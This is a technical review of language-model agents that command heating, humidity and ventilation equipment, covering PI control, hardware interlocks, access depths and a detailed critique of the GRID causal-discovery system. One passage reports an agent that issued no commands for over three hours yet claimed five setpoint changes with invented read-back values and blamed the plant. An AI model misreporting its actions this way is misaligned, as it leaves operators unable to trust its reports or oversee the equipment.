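# Language-model agents that command heating, humidity and ventilation equipment: limits and checks on their actions

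## How building equipment takes commands, and where a language model enters

Heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) systems keep the temperature, humidity and air quality of a building within chosen limits. According to *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), they use about 38% of the energy that buildings consume worldwide. For decades thermostats and fixed programs have run this equipment. Researchers have now begun to connect it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and in some trials the model's output switches a heater or moves a damper. An *agent* here is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it keeps reading data and issuing commands to reach a goal. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and judged that the evidence supports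 using language models mainly to interpret a building's data and documents, and much less to control its equipment directly.

### From the sensor to the damper

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses as its worked example the ventilation plant serving a fourth-floor classroom in a college building in Burnaby, Canada. An air-handling unit, a large cabinet of fans, filters and coils, mixes outdoor air with air returning from the rooms. It warms or cools the mixture and pushes it through ducts to seven zones, six of them classrooms. Each zone has a terminal box with a damper, a pivoting plate that widens or narrows the air's path. The dampers, the fans and the valves that admit hot or chilled water to the coils are *actuators*, the devices that act on the building.

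The temperature sensor on the classroom wall usually controls the damper indirectly. For boxes of this type, ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls*, a handbook chapter from the American engineering society for heating and cooling, describes two controllers in a chain. The first compares the room's temperature with its *setpoint*, the value it has to hold, and calculates how much air the room needs, between a minimum and a maximum. That airflow becomes the setpoint of the second controller, which measures the flow in the duct and moves the damper until the two match. If a neighbouring damper opens and the duct pressure drops, the second controller restores the airflow without waiting for the classroom to warm. A language model that picks the temperature setpoint therefore gives the first controller its target, while the existing controllers still set the airflow and move the damper.

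Each controller in the chain works by feedback: measure, compare, act, measure again. The crudest version is the on/off thermostat. It starts the heater when the temperature has fallen a fixed distance below the setpoint, stops it at the setpoint, and in between leaves it as it was. The gap prevents rapid switching, which wears out equipment, at the price of room temperatures that usually swing by 1.1 °C or more. Most HVAC loops do better with proportional-integral (PI) control, which sets the actuator's position u from the error e, the setpoint minus the measured value:

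u(t) = Kp · [ e(t) + (1/Ti) · ∫ e dt ]

Kp sets how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, and Ti sets how quickly the accumulated past error adds to that reaction. Without the integral term, the room never quite reaches its setpoint, because a proportional controller needs some error to keep the valve open. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a heated zone through a 3 °C drop in outdoor temperature. The zone temperature swung by about 1.7 °C under on/off control and settled 0.33 °C off target under proportional control, while PI control removed the offset after a peak deviation of about 0.19 °C.

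The integral keeps accumulating error if someone switches off the equipment but leaves its controller running. In another simulation, the heating was off from 22:00 to 06:00 while its PI controller kept running. The accumulated error held the valve fully open after the restart, and the zone overshot by more than 6 °C. Disabling the controller along with the plant kept the overshoot below 0.5 °C. An agent that turned off a heater but not its controller would risk the same overshoot.

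### The building management system and its clocks

A building management system (BMS) connects the separate control loops. Its computers collect readings, share values such as the outdoor temperature, raise alarms and run schedules. One documented schedule holds a zone at 21 °C from 7:00 to 22:00 and lets it fall to about 15.6 °C overnight. Each reading or setting on the network is a *point*, which is either read-only or writable for outside software. According to the ASHRAE chapter, heat pump setpoints are generally writable, but the manufacturer may make a point read-only if a wrong command could damage the machine, as with direct control of the compressor. Limits on outside commands therefore predate language models, and for some equipment the manufacturer has already set them.

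These parts respond at very different speeds. A relay switches at once, and a damper motor takes anywhere from seconds to a minute or two to finish its travel. Refrigeration equipment needs minutes, and its control programs commonly set minimum on and off times to keep compressors from cycling too often. Sudden changes elsewhere in the system can also disrupt it. For example, if many air handlers shut off together and the valve that keeps water moving through the chillers responds too slowly, the chillers trip on low flow or low temperature.

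Rooms respond more slowly still, since walls, floors and furniture have to warm up along with the air. Engineers measure this lag by the *time constant*, the time a system takes to complete 63.2% of its response to a sudden change. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues gave their simulated zone a time constant of 90 minutes. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, put it at about three hours for a working plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Each degree added to the supply-air setpoint there eventually warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C. If the response follows a simple exponential, about 5% of that warming, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, has occurred after ten minutes, which is how often Joo and Kim's program asked the agent to continue. An agent that judged a temperature command by the next reading would find no effect and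 might well issue another. Moisture responded faster in the same plant. The dew point, the temperature at which the air's moisture would condense, entered its target band within 15 to 21 minutes of the first accepted command.

### Protections that do not run in software

Built-in equipment has protections that work whatever the controllers and the BMS command. The standard example is the freezestat, a long, thin tube of refrigerant mounted next to a water coil. If any short stretch of the tube cools to about 3 °C, it trips a switch. HPAC's trade-magazine article *Freezestat Control Methods Protect Coils* says the standard practice for single-fan systems is to stop the fan and close the outdoor-air dampers before freezing air reaches the coil. In a control design published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (1998), the contacts of the low-temperature thermostat are in the fan's starter circuit.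 When they open, the fan loses power and relays lock it off, so no network message can keep it running.

Electric duct heaters have more layers of protection, because a heater that stays on without moving air can overheat and start a fire. ASHRAE calls for a switch that detects airflow and two high-limit thermostats. One thermostat normally turns off the control circuit when the temperature passes a safe level, and it resets itself. The backup cuts all current to the heater if other controls fail, and a person has to reset it by hand. An *interlock*, a connection that lets a device run only while a certain condition holds, also shuts off the heater whenever its fan stops, so a command for full heat with the fan off should produce no heat. Large fan systems have a pressure limit that cuts the fan's power, but the wheel's momentum can still damage the ducts, so designers add relief doors. Boilers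 come with flame-failure and high-temperature cut-outs, and the operating controls that installers add must leave these working in every mode.

These devices protect equipment, and they protect people mainly against fire and explosion. A bedroom can reach 32 °C, or a classroom can fill with stale air, without tripping any of them. Tripping also has drawbacks. For example, a freezestat that stops the supply fan to save a coil also stops the ventilation. A portable heater plugged into a wall socket has only the cut-outs inside its own casing.

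### What the agent adds, and what its text is

A language model takes in text and generates text, so it needs an ordinary program around it to control equipment. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) describes such a program for a simulated four-zone office. Every five minutes, the program writes the current temperatures, carbon dioxide levels, outdoor conditions and previous command into the model's prompt. The model replies in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields, with a number for each of seven actuators. A parser checks that all seven fields exist and contain numbers, replaces any out-of-range value with the nearest permitted one (called *clipping*), and passes the commands to the simulation. The simulation advances, and the new readings go into the next prompt. The model's reply also includes an explanation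 of its choice, which the program stores for later study but which has no effect on the equipment.

Other agents work through *tools*. The model writes a structured request, for example to read a sensor or change a humidity setpoint to 6, and the surrounding program carries it out and returns the outcome as text.

In both arrangements, the language model is neither a simulator nor a control algorithm, as Shioda and colleagues stress. A simulator computes the next temperature from heat flows and masses of air. A control algorithm such as the PI formula gives the same output for the same error history, and an engineer can work out beforehand whether the loop will settle. A language model produces a likely continuation of its prompt, which may or may not reflect much physics from its training. Shioda and colleagues tested this by asking models how a command would change the room five minutes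 later. The predictions of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that can run on site, were unreliable both before and after extra training on the control task. OpenAI's larger GPT-5, which also made its predictions without calculating a heat balance, recovered the effects in three of the four pairs they tested, so the weakness varies a lot between models.

An agent can report an action it never took, so only the command log can establish what it did. In one of Joo and Kim's runs, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes, but its responses during that time reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. When it twice read that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed the difference to the plant.

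### Four depths of access

At the lowest level of access, a language model only reads a building's data. *LLM-based Question-Answer Framework for Sensor-driven HVAC System Interaction* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes JARVIS, a system built at Yonsei University with LG Electronics that answers questions about a building's sensor data. One model turns the question into instructions, fixed code assembles the database query from them, further code does the arithmetic, and another model writes the answer. JARVIS uses fixed code for the query because, in a preliminary test on 80 questions, a model that wrote whole queries itself got fewer than 40% exactly right when people used everyday wording, and it often failed to leave out missing readings. JARVIS sends nothing to the equipment, so a mistake can affect a heater only if a person believes the answer and acts on it.

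An agent can go further and choose a setpoint. Joo and Kim let an agent change one setpoint per run, for example a humidity setpoint between 3% and 7%. One night the agent raised it from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% when the dew point approached the upper part of its target band. Each command first went to a *safety layer*, fixed code outside the model that accepts or refuses it. Accepted values went to the plant's industrial controller, the code read them back to confirm them, and the existing control system worked the equipment. This arrangement keeps the local loops and their protections in place, but it cannot improve a bad target, because a well-tuned loop will hold a room at 30 °C as tightly as at 21 °C.

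Switching a device takes a simpler command, either on or off. In *GRID*, Ehsan, Xia and Ortiz (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, write JSON commands for a heater, a fan and a humidifier on smart plugs. The program that parses the JSON, the relay in the plug and any thermostat inside the heater stand between the model and the heating element. The on/off thermostat described earlier also just switches a heater, but it has its own rule for when to stop. A plug that has received "on" stays on until another command arrives, which may never happen if the program crashes or the network drops.

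At the deepest level, the model sets the equipment's actuators directly. The agent in the four-zone office commanded seven at once: four zone dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the supply fan. Even with ten settings per actuator, there are ten million combinations at each decision, and the choices interact because opening one damper takes air from the other rooms. The agent also lacked readings of duct pressure, wall temperatures and the state of the coil. Its text output went through the parser, the clipping and a few built-in limits before reaching the equipment models. One of these limits kept dampers at least 40% open while the air handler ran. Shioda and colleagues point out that clipping keeps a command in range but does not guarantee comfort, ventilation or stability. They tested the agent in a simulator, so no occupants were affected.

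Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that, in another family of learning controllers, the physical loop stays the same and only the place where the learner attaches to it changes. That place determines which of the older safeguards still operate beneath it. How deep the learner attaches is only a rough guide to danger, because a plug-in heater in an occupied bedroom may do more harm than a damper command in a plant where every interlock works.

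### Watching two readings and changing one

Some agents act on a building to learn about causes that a log of readings does not reveal. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on smart homes, uses the example of a room with a heater, a window and an occupant whose presence can trigger the heater. In the log, the occupant's presence, a running heater and a warm room occur together, so the log alone does not show whether the heater warms the room, the occupant's body does, or people come in when it is warm. Switching the heater on while the room is empty helps to separate these explanations. If the room warms, the heater is a cause of warmth, and if nobody appears, the heater does not bring people in.

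Statisticians distinguish P(warm | heater on) from P(warm | do(heater = on)). The first is the share of readings that are warm when the heater happens to be running. The second is the share after an *intervention*, in which someone sets the heater to "on" regardless of what would normally trigger it. The two differ when something else affects both the heater and the room temperature, as the weather constantly does in buildings. On cold days heaters run longer and rooms near the windows are cooler, so heating can be correlated with cold rooms in a log. Ehsan and colleagues name such shared causes as a main obstacle to learning cause and effect from building data.

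Good control also hides cause and effect in the readings. A working PI loop raises the heat as the weather cools and lowers it as the sun comes in, so the heater's output varies all day while the room temperature stays nearly constant. Anyone who looked only for correlated readings would conclude that the heater has little effect on the temperature it is holding steady.

An intervention gets around this only if the experimenter also suspends the controller, which would otherwise counteract the change. The test also has to last long enough for the room to respond. In a chamber with a three-hour time constant, a ten-minute test of the heating would show almost no effect and could lead the experimenter to rule out a real cause. Over several hours, however, the sun moves and people come and go, so a single before-and-after comparison may attribute warmth from sunlight to the heater. Experimenters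 usually separate these effects by repeating the test at different hours and leaving the heater off in some of the trials.

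## From a causal question to a device command

GRID automates experiments of this kind. Ehsan and colleagues built it at Rutgers University to produce a *causal graph* of a room, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. The basic version has five variables. Temperature, humidity and air quality are inputs, which equipment can change, and energy consumption and occupant satisfaction are outcomes. The question "does temperature affect satisfaction?" then becomes whether the graph should include the arrow Temperature → Satisfaction.

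GRID rules out some arrows before it has any data. No arrow may leave an outcome, so in the graph satisfaction cannot affect temperature, even though it does when an occupant feels cold and turns up the thermostat. The graph also may not contain a cycle, which means it cannot include feedback loops, as *Causal Structure Learning* (Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen, 2017) points out. A thermostat works through a feedback loop, so GRID's graph leaves out the room's automatic control.

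### Three sources of arrows

The first proposals come from the PC algorithm, a standard statistical method named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. PC starts with a line between every pair of variables, then removes the line between any two that are unrelated, either across all readings or among readings where certain other variables are equal. For example, energy use and satisfaction may rise and fall together only because both depend on temperature, humidity and air quality. The two are then unrelated among readings that match on those three variables, so PC removes the line between them.

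PC infers direction when two unrelated variables each have a line to a third. If temperature and humidity are uncorrelated in the log but each has a line to satisfaction, both arrows must point at satisfaction. If satisfaction were instead their common cause or a link in a chain between them, temperature and humidity would be correlated. Without such a pattern, the data fit either direction and PC leaves the line without an arrowhead.

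The method assumes that no hidden variable drives two of the measured ones, and that no two influences cancel exactly. Both assumptions can fail in buildings. Weather is often a hidden variable, and a good PI loop makes the effects of heating and weather on temperature cancel, so PC could delete the line between a heater and the temperature it controls. GRID's version also tests for linear relations. Satisfaction peaks at a moderate temperature and falls on either side, so its linear correlation with temperature could be near zero over a wide range.

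SAM, the Structural Agnostic Model, can pick up curved relations. It trains a neural network to reproduce the data, with a table of weights W that records how strongly each variable feeds into each other one. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ1 · ‖W‖1 + λ2 · ‖W‖2² + γ · DAG(W)

The two middle terms penalise large weights and push weak ones towards zero, and the last term penalises cycles. GRID keeps an arrow if its final weight is above a cut-off that depends on the spread of all the weights.

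The third source is GPT-3.5-turbo. Its prompt gives it the role of an expert in causal discovery examining a smart room, lists the five variable names, and asks for a JSON object of nodes and arrows based on likely physical mechanisms, without cycles. The prompt printed by Ehsan and colleagues includes the instruction "analyze this dataset" but no readings, so the answer can only reflect what the model learned in training about rooms in general. It would be the same for a room whose humidifier is broken. The answer may also change from one run to the next, because GRID runs the model at a setting that makes its choice of words fairly random. Ehsan and colleagues list sensitivity to variable names as a known limitation.

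### The least agreed arrow goes first

GRID pools all the arrows and scores each by the share of the three methods that proposed it:

c(e) = (number of methods that include arrow e) / 3

An arrow from one method scores 0.33, and an arrow from all three scores 1. An arrow that has already passed an experiment also scores 1. GRID tests the lowest scores first, on the reasoning that an experiment tells you most where the methods disagree. (In discussing their results, Ehsan and colleagues write that the ranking directs exploration to high-confidence arrows, which contradicts their own description of the method.)

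With this ordering, GRID puts off testing an arrow that all three methods propose unless contrary evidence turns up, and it never tests an arrow that none of them proposed, so mistakes of either kind can remain. Agreement is also weaker evidence than a score of 1 suggests. PC and SAM use the same log, so a cold spell that moved several variables at once could cause the same error in both.

After each round, GRID adds the experimental readings to the log, gives them double weight, and runs the discovery methods again. It stops when every candidate arrow has passed a test, when it reaches a maximum number of rounds, or when its graph matches the true one. The last condition works only in a benchmark, where researchers have drawn the true graph beforehand. In an ordinary building, GRID would keep sending commands until it met one of the other two conditions.

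### What do(X = x) promises

GRID writes each experiment as do(X = x). In *Causal inference in statistics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines this as an operation on a model in which each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes, called its *parents* in the graph. The operation replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. *To do or not to do* explains that this removes every arrow into X from the graph.

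If the graph has no cycles and no hidden common causes, the probability of any full set of readings is a product with one factor per variable, the probability of that variable given its parents. An intervention on X removes the factor for X and fixes X at x0 in all the others:

P(v1, …, vk | do(X = x0)) = ∏ P(vi | pai), taken over every variable except X, with X = x0

Pearl calls this the *truncated factorisation*. Any combination of readings in which X is not x0 has probability zero. *Estimating causal effects with a non-paranormal method* includes this case as a second line of the formula.

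An invented example shows what the missing factor does. Half the days are cold and half are mild, and an automatic control runs the heater on 90% of the cold days and 10% of the mild ones. With the heater on, the room gets warm on 50% of cold days and 90% of mild days. With it off, the figures are 10% and 60%. Anyone reading the log would find a warm room on 54% of the days when the heater ran and on 55% of the days when it did not, and might conclude that the heater does nothing. The truncated factorisation drops the factor for how the heater responds to the weather, and so averages over all days alike:

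P(warm | do(heater on)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(warm | do(heater off)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35

The heater doubles the chance of a warm room.

The version that Ehsan and colleagues print is different:

P(X1, …, Xn | do(Xj = xj′)) = P(Xj = xj′) · ∏ P(Xi | pa(Xi) without Xj), over every i except j

The factor in front is fine if it means the experimenter's own choice, which has probability 1. The problem is in the product, which removes Xj from the parents of the variables it affects. Taken literally, the formula gives the intervention no effect, so in the example the chance of a warm room would be 54.5% whether the experimenter switched the heater on or off. A later formula, meant to give the effect of one variable on another, is printed with the same variable on both sides. These look like slips in the write-up. GRID estimates effects from readings taken before and after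 a command, which requires neither formula, so the errors probably did not change its results.

### The command and its declared ranges

To test an arrow, GRID prompts GPT-3.5-turbo to turn the question into a command in JSON, within the variable's bounds and what the authors call system logic. Code parses the JSON and executes it. If an attempt fails, the code retries with exponential backoff, meaning that it waits longer after each failure. The model of what a command does to the room is one line:

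X_Temp ← X_Temp + δ_heat · s_heater

Here s_heater is 1 for on and 0 for off, and δ_heat is a calibrated number of degrees. For humidity and air quality Ehsan and colleagues say only that the commands have similar forms, which would give

X_Hum ← X_Hum + δ_hum · s_humidifier

X_AQ ← X_AQ + δ_fan · s_fan

On an air-quality index a higher number means dirtier air, so δ_fan would have to be negative for a fan that helps.

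A heating command adds to whatever temperature the room would otherwise have had, and weather, sunshine and people continue to act on it. The operation do(X = x) would instead fix the temperature at, say, 22 °C whatever the weather does. Heinze-Deml and colleagues distinguish the two as an additive or "shift" intervention and a do-intervention. A shift can still reveal a cause if its timing is unrelated to the other influences on the room, but it cannot set the room to a chosen value. A heater can also only raise the temperature, so GRID can write do(Temperature = 18 °C) for a room at 22 °C but has to wait for the room to cool.

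Ehsan and colleagues declare a range of 18–30 °C for temperature, 30–70% for relative humidity and 0–500 for the air-quality index. They describe the temperature range as a safe operating bound that follows ASHRAE guidelines, but they cite the web page of an energy-prediction contest that ASHRAE ran on Kaggle, a data-science site. The air-quality range covers the whole US index, from clean air to hazardous, so it excludes nothing. In a simulation with noisy sensors, they widened the temperature range to 18–40 °C to see how the method coped with extremes. This is reasonable in a simulation, but it also suggests that the ranges serve to describe the variables in a data set at least as much as to protect people.

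### One question, to the relay and back

GRID commanded real devices in only one of its six test settings, a controlled office space where it used the smart plugs to control the heater, fan and humidifier. Each plug also measured the electricity its device drew. Two Govee H5179 sensors measured temperature to within 0.3 °C and humidity to within 3 percentage points, and a BME680 sensor added an air-quality reading. Hardware limits kept GRID to 15 iterations there, compared with 60 in the simulated and data-set trials. Software computed satisfaction from the air-quality reading and the comfort formulas of ISO 7730, an international standard, using fixed assumptions about the occupant, and nobody in the room rated their comfort.

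Suppose only the language model proposed Temperature → Satisfaction. The arrow scores 0.33 and goes to the front of the queue. The room is at 20 °C and the computed satisfaction is 82%. The numbers in this example are made up, and so are the command's field names, because Ehsan and colleagues do not print a command. The steps would be as follows.

1. The program asks GPT-3.5-turbo for an experiment on temperature. The reply is {"device": "heater", "state": "on", "target": 22}.
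2. The parser reads the fields, and the program sends "on" to the heater's plug. Nothing in that message contains the number 22.
3. The relay closes and the heater starts to draw 1,000 watts, which the plug's meter confirms.
4. Twenty minutes later the sensors read 22 °C. The comfort formula now gives a satisfaction of 93%.
5. The program subtracts the earlier figure from the later one, finds a rise of 11 points, and compares it with a threshold. If the rise is large enough, the arrow stays in the graph.

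The one-line model fits this story if δ_heat is 2 °C, but only because the heater ran for twenty minutes. A slightly more realistic model balances the heat that enters the room against the heat that leaves it:

C · dT/dt = Q · s − U · (T − T0)

T0 is the temperature at which the room would settle without the heater, Q is the heater's power, U is the heat the room loses for each degree above T0, and C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree. If U is 100 watts per degree and the time constant, C/U, is 90 minutes, the same "on" command warms the room by 1 °C in ten minutes, 2 °C in twenty, almost 5 °C in an hour and 8.6 °C in three hours. A room that started at 22 °C would pass GRID's upper limit of 30 °C after about two hours and 25 minutes, even though the program had sent one valid command with a target well inside the range.

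The one-line model leaves out how long the heater stays on, heat loss and delay. Its temperature jumps at once, climbs by another δ with each "on" without ever levelling off, and stays where it is after "off", whereas a real room drifts back slowly. Ten minutes after the heater in the example switches off, which is as long as GRID's stabilisation window, the room is still 1.8 °C warmer than at the start, so a new experiment would begin with that leftover warmth. Retrying an "on" command changes nothing at a relay that is already on, but applying the one-line update twice heats the simulated room twice.

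Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their actuator model "abstracts real HVAC dynamics for tractability" and leave physical realism to later work. This simplification matters for the simulated experiments and for anyone who might use the one-line model to judge whether a command is safe to send. It could not make the sensor readings in the office test wrong, because those measured the response of a real room.

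The heater also changes more than temperature. Warming air from 20 to 22 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity from 50% to about 44%, and the comfort formula also includes humidity. The heater's electricity use adds to energy consumption as soon as the relay closes, before the room warms. Heinze-Deml and colleagues describe the same difficulty in genetics, where an experiment meant to silence one gene may affect others. They suggest modelling such an experiment as an intervention on every variable it directly affects. By that standard, "heater on" is an intervention on both temperature and energy use, but GRID's notation includes only one of them.

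### What the model decides and what code decides

| Step | Language model | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Propose arrows | Draws one of the three graphs | PC and SAM produce the other two |
| Choose the arrow to test | No part | Ranks arrows by agreement |
| Write the experiment | Writes the JSON command | Supplies the prompt |
| Carry it out | No part | Parses, sends, retries |
| Check the value against its range | Receives the bounds as an instruction | Not specified |
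| Judge the result | No part | Compares the change with a threshold |

So GPT-3.5-turbo does not choose the next arrow or decide whether an arrow is kept, but it writes the only message that reaches a device. Ehsan and colleagues say that the variable bounds constrain the commands, but they do not say where. The bounds may be only in the prompt, which the model could fail to follow, or the parser may also check them and reject a reply with a target of 45 °C. They also do not say whether anything switches the heater off when the room itself reaches 30 °C. For an on/off device, that check matters more than checking the target, because the plug never receives the target.

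The code would settle these questions, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no public repository. The GRID paper says in one passage that its code, data and prompts are openly available, and in another that the authors will release them.

Some later papers describe this step more fully. *ThermoLLM* (2026), which controls several zones of a simulated building, includes action bounds and notes on cause and effect in its prompt. Its controller applies predefined fallback rules if the model returns an out-of-range setpoint or the call to the model fails. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) favours native function calling over parsing free text, so the model must answer with the name of a permitted tool and its arguments. That would prevent a malformed command, but the temperature in a well-formed call to heat a bedroom to 45 °C would still need to be checked.

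### Whether the model should design the experiment

GRID uses a fixed rule to pick the arrow and uses the language model only to generate the command. Two benchmarks from late 2026 suggest this split is reasonable for most models, though perhaps not for the strongest.

Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 small simulated systems of four to seven variables, allowed a limited number of interventions, and asked for the causal graph. They compared the models with the PC algorithm plus a crude rule, which was to intervene on the variable with the most undirected lines, push it 3 units above its average, and see which neighbours moved. On a score that combines the share of proposed arrows that were right with the share of true arrows found, PC and the rule reached 42.7%, Sonnet 31.7%, random graphs 23.6% and GPT-5.4 22.9%. Access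 to statistical tools did not help the models. With the tools, they ran more tests, intervened less and committed to fewer arrows.

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined where such agents go wrong by running 13 models through 6,727 simulated tasks. The variable names were meaningless, so the models could not rely on the kind of general knowledge GPT-3.5-turbo uses in GRID. In the tasks with linear relations, 94.4% of the errors the researchers could attribute came from designing the experiments rather than interpreting the results. Where no variable acted on the outcome through another, 69% of the errors came from never testing a variable. Where variables did act through others, 42% came from never testing a variable and 44% from changing one variable while letting the others change with it. When given finished experiments that held the other variables fixed,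 Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right direct causes in 14 of 15 cases, compared with 9 of 15 when the experiments let the others vary. GRID's heater test also lets another variable vary, since humidity changes with temperature.

A five-step procedure in the prompt got three models to run controlled experiments they had never run without it, and they then found the exact set of causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without the procedure. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CausaLab* that agents also stop experimenting too early, and that making them check their conclusions for consistency reduces this problem. In all these simulated laboratories, a badly designed experiment uses up some of the agent's budget or lowers its score, and none of them includes a room that takes hours to cool down or a person in it.

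### Questions that end in a simulation

Much of the later work on what-if questions about buildings answers them by simulation, without sending commands to equipment. In *OptAgent* (2026), a building manager asks how energy use, cost and comfort would change with a more efficient heating and cooling system and a larger battery, and what lowering the setpoint by 2 °C for two hours beforehand would do. The agents extract the numbers, simulate the building with and without the changes, and report the differences. *A Conversational Agentic Interface to Physics-Based Household Digital Twins* (2026) does much the same for a single household. It converts a request to see July's cooling load with the setpoint at 24 °C into structured simulation inputs, and fixed code extracts the summary figures from the output.

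A simulator can also run the same afternoon twice, which is impossible in a real room. *ThermoForce* (2026) uses pairs of runs in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator. Only the setpoint schedule differs within each pair, while the weather and all other conditions are identical, so the schedule accounts for the whole difference in results. GRID's before-and-after comparison in the office can also reflect anything else that changed in the meantime. However, the paired runs describe the simulated building, so they will not show the effects of a blocked duct or an open window in the real one.

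Agents that do send commands can start from a complaint instead of a causal question. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) gives the example of an occupant who says the room feels stuffy and asks for a fix, and an agent that adjusts airflow and setpoints in response. This takes one step, compared with several in GRID, and it assumes that more air would make the room feel better, which GRID was built to investigate.

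## What the room's response proves, and what the risk scores measure

GRID would test whether more air helps a stuffy room by running the fan and comparing readings from before and after. Ehsan and colleagues define the effect of a variable Xi on another variable Xj as

Δij = E[Xj | do(Xi = xi′)] − E[Xj | do(Xi = xi)]

where E stands for the average, xi for the starting value and xi′ for the new one. GRID runs the test three times. If Xj changes by more than 0.1 in either direction in at least one trial, the arrow from Xi to Xj stays in the graph. Otherwise GRID discards it.

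### One pass out of three

GRID's rule, which accepts an arrow if at least one of three trials passes, lets in many false arrows. Suppose the fan has no effect on satisfaction, but in 5% of trials a cloud, a visitor or something else moves the reading past the threshold. The chance of at least one pass in three trials is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If GRID required two passes, the chance would be 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. The stricter rule would also miss more real arrows. An effect that shows up in 80% of trials passes GRID's rule 99.2% of the time and the stricter one 89.6% of the time. If the graph will later guide commands to a heater, the stricter rule still looks better.

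These figures assume that disturbances are independent from one trial to the next. In the office test, GRID left as little as five minutes between commands, and the sun can warm a room all afternoon, so a single disturbance could push all three trials past the threshold. Randomising the trials would fix this, but requiring more passes would not. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) sets out when a difference between treated and untreated groups proves a cause. The outcome must not influence the treatment, nothing may influence both, and nobody may select the data by their results. Using a coin flip to decide whether the heater runs meets the second condition. GRID does not randomise its trials, and keeping a causal arrow on the best of three trials comes close to breaking the third condition.

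Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, describe a small computer-controlled wind tunnel in which they tested the arrows of its causal diagram by randomised trial. The computer randomly picks one of two values for one variable, holds the others fixed, waits, takes a reading and repeats. A statistical test compares the two sets of readings. All but one of the arrows passed with a p-value below 0.0001. The exception, the exhaust fan's effect on pressure at the intake, shows that weather can hide a real effect even in a careful experiment. The effect was a few pascals, and they measured it on a windy day when the outside pressure swung by about 100 pascals. The p-value was 0.082, though a more sensitive test gave 0.029.

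A wind tunnel responds in seconds, but a room takes hours. Liu and colleagues use a standard rule for the number of readings each group needs:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the ordinary variation in the outcome and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting that effect, with a 5% false-alarm rate. For an effect as large as σ, it requires 16 trials with the heater on and 16 with it off. If each trial takes three hours and the room then needs three hours to recover, the experiment lasts eight days, which is longer than GRID's entire week-long office test.

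### A threshold without a unit

Ehsan and colleagues call the threshold of 0.1 "domain-specific" but do not give its unit, and their paper allows at least three readings.

In the variables' own units, the threshold for a temperature change would be 0.1 °C. The office sensors were accurate to ±0.3 °C, but a constant error cancels when readings from before and after a command are compared. The scatter between readings matters more, and the accuracy figure does not give it. For satisfaction, the threshold would be a tenth of a percentage point. In the made-up example where 2 °C of warming raised satisfaction by 11 points, a drift of 0.02 °C would be enough to pass that threshold.

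Elsewhere in the paper, the formula for effect size divides the change by the variable's standard deviation before the command. If that formula applies here and the noise is normally distributed, two single measurements from an undisturbed room would differ by more than the threshold about 94% of the time. Reducing false alarms to 5% would require averaging about 770 independent measurements before the command and as many after it.

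A third possibility is that 0.1 applies to the office data after preprocessing, which rescaled each variable to run from 0 to 1. If the scale covers the declared ranges, 0.1 equals 1.2 °C, 4 percentage points of humidity or 10 points of satisfaction. That would be a sensible threshold, and the 11-point rise would just pass.

So the same number could describe an almost worthless test or a fairly strict one. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) avoids this problem by calling an intervention strong only if the change is large enough, relative to the noise, for a statistical test to detect. Ehsan and colleagues do apply a statistical test when calculating costs for the baseline methods, along with a cut-off of 0.05 that they label Cohen's medium effect. The conventional value is 0.5 standard deviations, ten times their cut-off.

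GRID can also miss slow effects, because it checks the response over a short window first and moves to a longer one only if the reading has already changed enough. In the Korean test chamber, a one-degree setpoint change warms the air by about a hundredth of a degree in ten minutes, so a real arrow could fail the short check three times in a row.

### What else changes when the heater runs

Heating a room can lower its relative humidity considerably. Without added moisture, a room that starts at 20 °C and 50% would fall to about 37% at 25 °C and about 27.5% at 30 °C, GRID's maximum temperature. The last figure is below GRID's minimum humidity, so a permitted temperature command can push humidity outside the allowed range without any command to the humidifier.

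This also affects what a passed test proves, because the comfort formula uses both temperature and humidity. Liu and colleagues distinguish the direct effect of a variable, with all the others held fixed, from its total effect along every route. If all the relations are linear and humidity is the only intermediate step, then

total effect = direct effect + (effect of temperature on humidity) × (effect of humidity on satisfaction)

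GRID's before-and-after difference measures the total effect of temperature on satisfaction. A pass shows that temperature affects satisfaction by some route, but an arrow in the graph is supposed to mean a direct effect. The direct and indirect effects can also cancel. If the extra warmth raised satisfaction by 3 points and the drier air lowered it by 3, GRID would wrongly discard the arrow from temperature to satisfaction.

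To isolate the direct effect, an experimenter needs to hold fixed only the variables through which the cause affects the outcome. Here that means humidity, so the humidifier could run during the heating test to keep the room at 50% humidity, but its electricity use would add to the energy reading.

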